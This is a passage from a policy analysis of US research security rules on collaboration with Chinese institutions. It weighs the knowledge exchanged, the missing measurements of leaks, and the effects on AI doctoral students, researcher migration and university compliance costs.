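Counting only the knowledge that leaves the United States omits what American researchers gain from openness. They read Chinese papers, and JASON noted in 2024 that China publishes more scholarly papers a year than any other country. US labs can download Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. In a joint project, American researchers can learn about their Chinese partner's methods and failed experiments as well as share their own.

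Openness also speeds up American science, as the Corson panel argued in 1982. American labs learn from each other through the same papers that Chinese labs read.

The main counterargument is that the exchange is unequal. China's government directs civilian research toward military needs under its military-civil fusion policy, and it has begun to restrict what leaves the country, starting reviews of major data exports in 2022. In April 2023, a national research database cut off 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China from some of its material. JASON called the contrast with open science an "extreme asymmetry" and concluded that it could severely limit what US scientists gain from working with Chinese organizations.

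This argument is strong for partnerships, because a US university can insist on equal access to data and equipment and leave if the partner refuses. It is weaker for publication. If American labs stopped publishing because China had closed a database, they would lose the benefit of each other's work and still lack the data.

The balance also varies by partner. A joint paper with a machine learning group that posts its code and data is a fair exchange by most standards. A laboratory that must look for weapons uses in everything it studies, and uses an English name that hides its purpose, is a poor partner even if its science is excellent. JASON thinks the greater long-term threat may come from China's own directed research, which rules on American campuses would not slow.

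### What nobody has measured

No public study appears to have measured any of the following:

- how much unpublished research leaves universities improperly in a year;
- how much time or money a foreign recipient saved by getting it;
- what share of undisclosed ties the agencies find;
- whether any of the rules has reduced actual losses.

There is no separate estimate for AI either. In 2019 JASON urged NSF to work with intelligence agencies to give university leaders and faculty an evidence-based account of the problem's scale. Keiser told Congress in July 2026 that NSF was funding research to improve the numbers, so they are evidently still poor.

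The agencies could measure undisclosed ties fairly easily with random audits. At present they mostly investigate tips and suspicious records, so a rise in cases may reflect more misconduct or just more investigation. If NSF picked 1,000 awards at random, checked the disclosures thoroughly and found serious omissions in ten, it could estimate a rate of 1 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Repeating the audit after a rule change would show whether the rate had changed, although it would still miss well-hidden ties.

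Theft and informal transfers of know-how are much harder to count because nobody files records of them. The 2026 bans will almost certainly reduce the number of papers that American and listed Chinese institutions write together. That drop would show only that universities complied, though officials will be tempted to present it as proof of better security. Determining whether less know-how was leaving would require finding out what the Chinese laboratories could no longer do.

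## Evidence on what the rules cost

Declines in enrollment and research are easier to measure than leaks, because universities record who enrolls and scientists' work can be tracked through papers and grants. It is harder to tell how much of any decline the rules caused, because visa policy, budget cuts, the pandemic and the growth of Chinese science all affected the same people in the same years.

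### Who works in AI labs

Temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, an annual census by the federal science statistics center. They earned 38 percent of doctorates in science and engineering as a whole.

In its 2025 survey, the Computing Research Association counted 16,989 doctoral students in computer science. It classed 9,714 as nonresidents (neither citizens nor permanent residents) and 4,930 as residents. The status of the other 2,345 was unknown.

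Established researchers also come largely from abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) uses a sample of authors from the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those at US institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. By 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become permanent residents or citizens.

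### Closing a project to foreign students

Among computer science doctoral students whose status is known, 66 percent are nonresidents. If a defense agency limited a project to US citizens and permanent residents, a professor with six doctoral students would therefore have to exclude about four of them on average. That average would be 3.4 if every student of unknown status were a resident and 4.3 if none were. The example lab, which would lose two of its three junior members, is typical.

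Averages don't show how unevenly the rule would affect research groups. If students joined groups at random, about a third of six-student groups would have no more than one eligible member, and only about one group in 700 could keep all six. Real groups are less mixed because students often follow friends and former classmates to a professor, so the rule would barely affect some labs while others would lose all their students.

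Hiring Americans instead would work for a few labs but not for the whole field. In 2025, the departments in the survey took in 780 new doctoral students known to be residents, across all of computer science. If 50 labs each tried to replace four people, they would need 200, about a quarter of that intake.

### Who stays and who leaves

Most foreign students who earn US science and engineering doctorates stay in the country. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent of Chinese students and 86 percent of Indian students still lived in the US in 2023, according to NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025). In AI, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed US doctorates through 2018 stayed at least five years, according to a Georgetown University study cited in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

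At those rates, turning away 100 Chinese doctoral students would prevent about 17 people from leaving with American training, but the country would lose about 83 who would have stayed. That looks like a poor trade unless those who leave matter far more than those who stay.

Some researchers who leave for China matter a great deal. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions six years later. Ten had gone to China, including Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. But nobody could have predicted this at his visa interview, and a rule strict enough to exclude him would have excluded most of the 87 too.

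More recent figures are worse for the United States. The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie China reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The sample was 10,280 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference (*Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI*, from the Greek outlet InfoCom, 2026).

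About half of China's gain in researchers between 2022 and 2025 would have happened even if those with Chinese first degrees had been no more likely to work in China. Their share of the sample grew from 46 to 57 percent, and the proportion of them working in China grew from 57 to 69 percent. Together, these changes raised the share of all researchers who had Chinese first degrees and worked in China from 26 to 39 percent. If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57 percent, that share would still have reached 32 percent.

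American barriers can explain only part of the other half. InfoCom reports that Damien Ma, who led the study, also pointed to China's strong AI industry, where pay has come close to Silicon Valley levels. And the share of AI researchers working in the United States who have first degrees from China still rose by four percentage points.

### Who still comes

Figures on arrivals vary widely depending on which people they include. The figures in the table come from Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*, the Computing Research Association's survey, and the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index.

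| Group | Latest yearly change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New international students, all levels and fields | −18% | Higher Ed Dive |
| International master's students | −22% | Higher Ed Dive |
| International doctoral students | +3% | Higher Ed Dive |
| New computer science doctoral students, American and foreign | −15% | Computing Research Association |
| AI researchers and developers moving to the United States | −80% | Stanford HAI |

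Headlines about foreign enrollment mostly reflect master's students, who do little of the research in an AI lab. Doctoral numbers kept growing this fall, with 6 percent more doctoral visas in October than a year earlier, according to Homeland Security records cited in Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (2026). But these totals include people who arrived years ago, so they would be slow to show a drop in new students.

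The 15 percent fall in new computer science doctoral students is therefore a better early warning, though it is unclear whether security rules caused it. Foreign applications to computing doctoral programs rose 88 percent between 2022 and 2025, so demand was strong, at least before the latest visa limits. Departments may have had fewer places to offer. MIT reported a 20 percent drop in federal funding and an equal cut in graduate admissions, according to The World's *International student enrollment at US colleges falls 3%* (2026). The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* lists visa and immigration problems as one of several likely causes of the wider decline in computing enrollment.

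Stanford HAI also reports that arrivals of AI researchers and developers have fallen 89 percent since 2017. For every 100 who came in 2017, 11 came in the latest year and 55 the year before, so about half the fall happened in one year. That timing suggests recent immigration policy or the job market is a more likely cause than the China Initiative, which ended in 2022.

### Studies of the China Initiative

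The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022. In 2018 NIH also began asking universities about scientists' undisclosed foreign support, so studies of this period usually cannot separate their effects.

The best-known evidence on fear is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023), a survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at US universities conducted in the last months of the China Initiative. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Engineering and computer science faculty were among the most likely to say so.

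The respondents were not a random sample, and the researchers warn that the likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect. Respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian violence (65 percent) almost as often as government investigations (67 percent). Thinking about leaving also does not mean that a respondent will leave.

Xie and colleagues tracked actual departures through the affiliations on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning to China each year as in 2005–2010. By 2021, it was five to six times as many in every field except the life sciences. Most of the growth therefore came before the Initiative could have had much effect, and some of it must be due to the larger number of Chinese scientists in the United States.

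Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used a stronger design. They compared two groups of US life scientists before and after the NIH inquiries began: 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China and 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. Relative to the second group, the first group's output fell by 2.1 percent and citations to its work fell by 10.1 percent.

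The 2.1 percent fall in output is small, amounting to about one paper every eight years for the scientists with Chinese ties, who had averaged 5.9 papers a year. The fall in citations is more serious, but citations measure attention as well as quality, and a scientist who stops working with Chinese colleagues may lose readers in China.

The pandemic is the main alternative to the researchers' explanation, but the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Still, the researchers' data end in 2021, while China's borders were still largely closed, so travel restrictions could explain part of the later decline. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), which examined joint US-Chinese papers through 2021, also judged that politics had mattered more than the pandemic.

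*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to AI because it covers science and engineering broadly. It matched 6,926 scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked with foreign colleagues but not Chinese ones. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison with the second group. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, against 95 percent of the second, a gap equivalent to about 200 scientists. The losses were concentrated in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and physical sciences.

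Many of these scientists changed topics. On average this softened the loss of funding, but it did not help those in the most exposed fields, those of Asian descent or those early in their careers.

The study cannot show whether agencies turned these scientists down or the scientists stopped applying, as many in the survey said they wanted to. Some people who stop publishing also remain in science. Some computer scientists, for example, join companies that keep their work secret, though this would explain the gap only if people with Chinese ties did so more often than others.

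Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 US universities. About half had started since 2018, which Wang takes as a sign that tensions drove out senior people. This is weak evidence of an exodus, because the study has no comparison group and rapid hiring in the field would produce much the same pattern.

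### Newer limits on the same people

Several recent measures affect foreign researchers whatever they work on, and even if they have no ties to a listed institution.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule requiring student visa holders to apply for an extension if they stay longer than four years. More than 95 percent of noncitizen doctoral students in physics and astronomy take longer than that to finish, according to AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026). Students already in a program could stay until its end date, up to November 2030. A judge has temporarily blocked the rule, as CBS News' *Fewer foreign students studying at U.S. universities due to Trump administration policies* reported in November. If it takes effect, a typical doctoral student would have to apply for an extension near the end of the dissertation.

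The department has also proposed charging universities for each graduate who uses Optional Practical Training, which lets former students work in their field for up to three years. CBS News reports a fee of $70,000, and Higher Ed Dive reports up to $100,000. In 2024, 90 percent of foreign computer science doctorate recipients with definite plans expected to stay in the country, and many of them start their careers on Optional Practical Training.

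Hiring from abroad has also become more expensive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B work visa petitions for people outside the country, initially for 12 months. A university hiring a postdoc from Bangalore at $65,000 a year would have paid more for the petition than for the first year's salary. The payment favored candidates already in the United States.

Some states have their own rules. A 2023 Florida law requires public universities to get state approval before hiring many people from China and six other countries, even as graduate assistants. Chinese students have challenged the law in court. A Chinese doctoral student who loses an assistantship can also lose their place in the program, because the assistantship pays their tuition.

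Federal laboratories and agencies also have their own access rules. NASA confirmed in September 2025 that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its buildings and networks. Like the Energy Department's approval rule for noncitizens, NASA's restriction can keep a student out of a partner laboratory even when export rules allow the work.

China has also tightened its rules. InfoCom describes Chinese rules that let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years if those citizens break export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. A Chinese student in an American AI lab now has to consider both governments' rules before visiting home.

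### Money and staff time

COGR, the association of research universities, surveyed institutions in 2022 about the new disclosure rules. It projected average first-year costs of more than $100,000 at smaller institutions and more than $400,000 at mid-size and large ones. These estimates may be high because they came from the institutions that pay the costs. But they predate the training requirement and leave out the cost of the research security programs.

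The rules cost small institutions more relative to their size. A $100,000 cost is 0.5 percent of the total for a college with $20 million a year in research, while a $400,000 cost is 0.04 percent for a university with $1 billion. The college is too small to need a research security program, but its professors fill in the same disclosure forms, and it may have only one administrator to check them.

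Other burdens affect particular projects. An enclave can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an export licence can take a semester. Training is a small burden by comparison. If 2,000 faculty members each spend an hour a year on a course, the university loses about as much time as one full-time employee works in a year.

Uncertainty adds to the cost because universities must rewrite their forms and retrain their staff each time the rules change. Aiken and colleagues want agencies to apply uniform rules and settle on a stable set quickly. They also ask agencies not to hold past ties against researchers if those ties were legal, and even encouraged, at the time. The Defense Department's review comes close to holding such ties against researchers, because it applies today's lists to older papers.

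The agencies are also short of staff. Representative Ro Khanna told a House hearing in July that NSF's research security office had shrunk from ten staff members to five since the end of 2024, according to AIP. Over the same period, NSF extended its TRUST reviews and began preparing a ban on work with listed organizations.

A ban suits such a small office because it saves NSF staff time, but it moves much of the work to universities. Researchers also lose some partnerships that a careful reviewer would have allowed.

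### Losses the government intends

Some of these losses are intended. If a professor stops working with a Chinese weapons laboratory, supporters of the rules would count the loss of joint papers as a success. The studies of output and funding do not separate such partnerships from harmless ones. In Jia and colleagues' study, a single joint paper with any Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 put a scientist in the affected group.

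Supporters can also point out that most collaboration is still lawful. A lab can work with colleagues in Toronto or Zurich, or with colleagues in China whose institution is not on a restricted list. But the scientists in Jia and colleagues' study found it hard to replace Chinese partners, at least in the first few years. Several told interviewers they had become less willing to start projects with anyone in China.

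In *Research at Risk*, Koizumi (2026) objects that NSF's ban applies even when the foreign partner receives no NSF money and the results are public. The objection is persuasive for published results, but not for the unpublished know-how that collaborators share.

Clearer rules might reduce researchers' fear. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 84 percent of those who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. A common form and precise definitions would address that fear directly. The head of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which commissioned the survey, has said that written, specific policies increase transparency and reduce racial bias, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the NIH investigations.

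A list is clear at any given time, but it can change. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading universities, were recently added to the Section 1286 list, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). Repeating the 2021–22 survey once NSF's ban has been in force for a year would show whether fixed lists reduce or increase people's fear.

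NSF has become less willing to accept risk. In 2024 its research security chief warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk," according to a Science article quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In 2026 the agency decided that no safeguards were enough for listed partners.

Restricting Chinese students would also slow China less than it once might have. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces researchers who work on its most advanced models and have never trained, worked or published abroad.

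### Costs particular to AI

Chemists and computer scientists do most of the same paperwork. They fill in the same disclosure forms, take the same training and depend on the same understaffed NSF office. The visa limits and hiring fees also apply across fields.

A rule limiting all federal research to citizens and permanent residents would remove about twice as many students from an AI lab as from the average science and engineering lab. Visa holders earn 38 percent of science and engineering doctorates, so the rule would remove about two students from an average group of six. In a computer science group of that size, it would remove about four.

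AI researchers also have unusually good alternatives to university jobs. About 61 percent of new computing PhDs with known jobs go to industry, according to the Computing Research Association. Companies do not face grant conditions unless they take federal research money. Of the 87 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang found still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. If restrictions push one of those professors into a company, the researcher stays in the country, but the university loses someone who trains doctoral students and publishes results.
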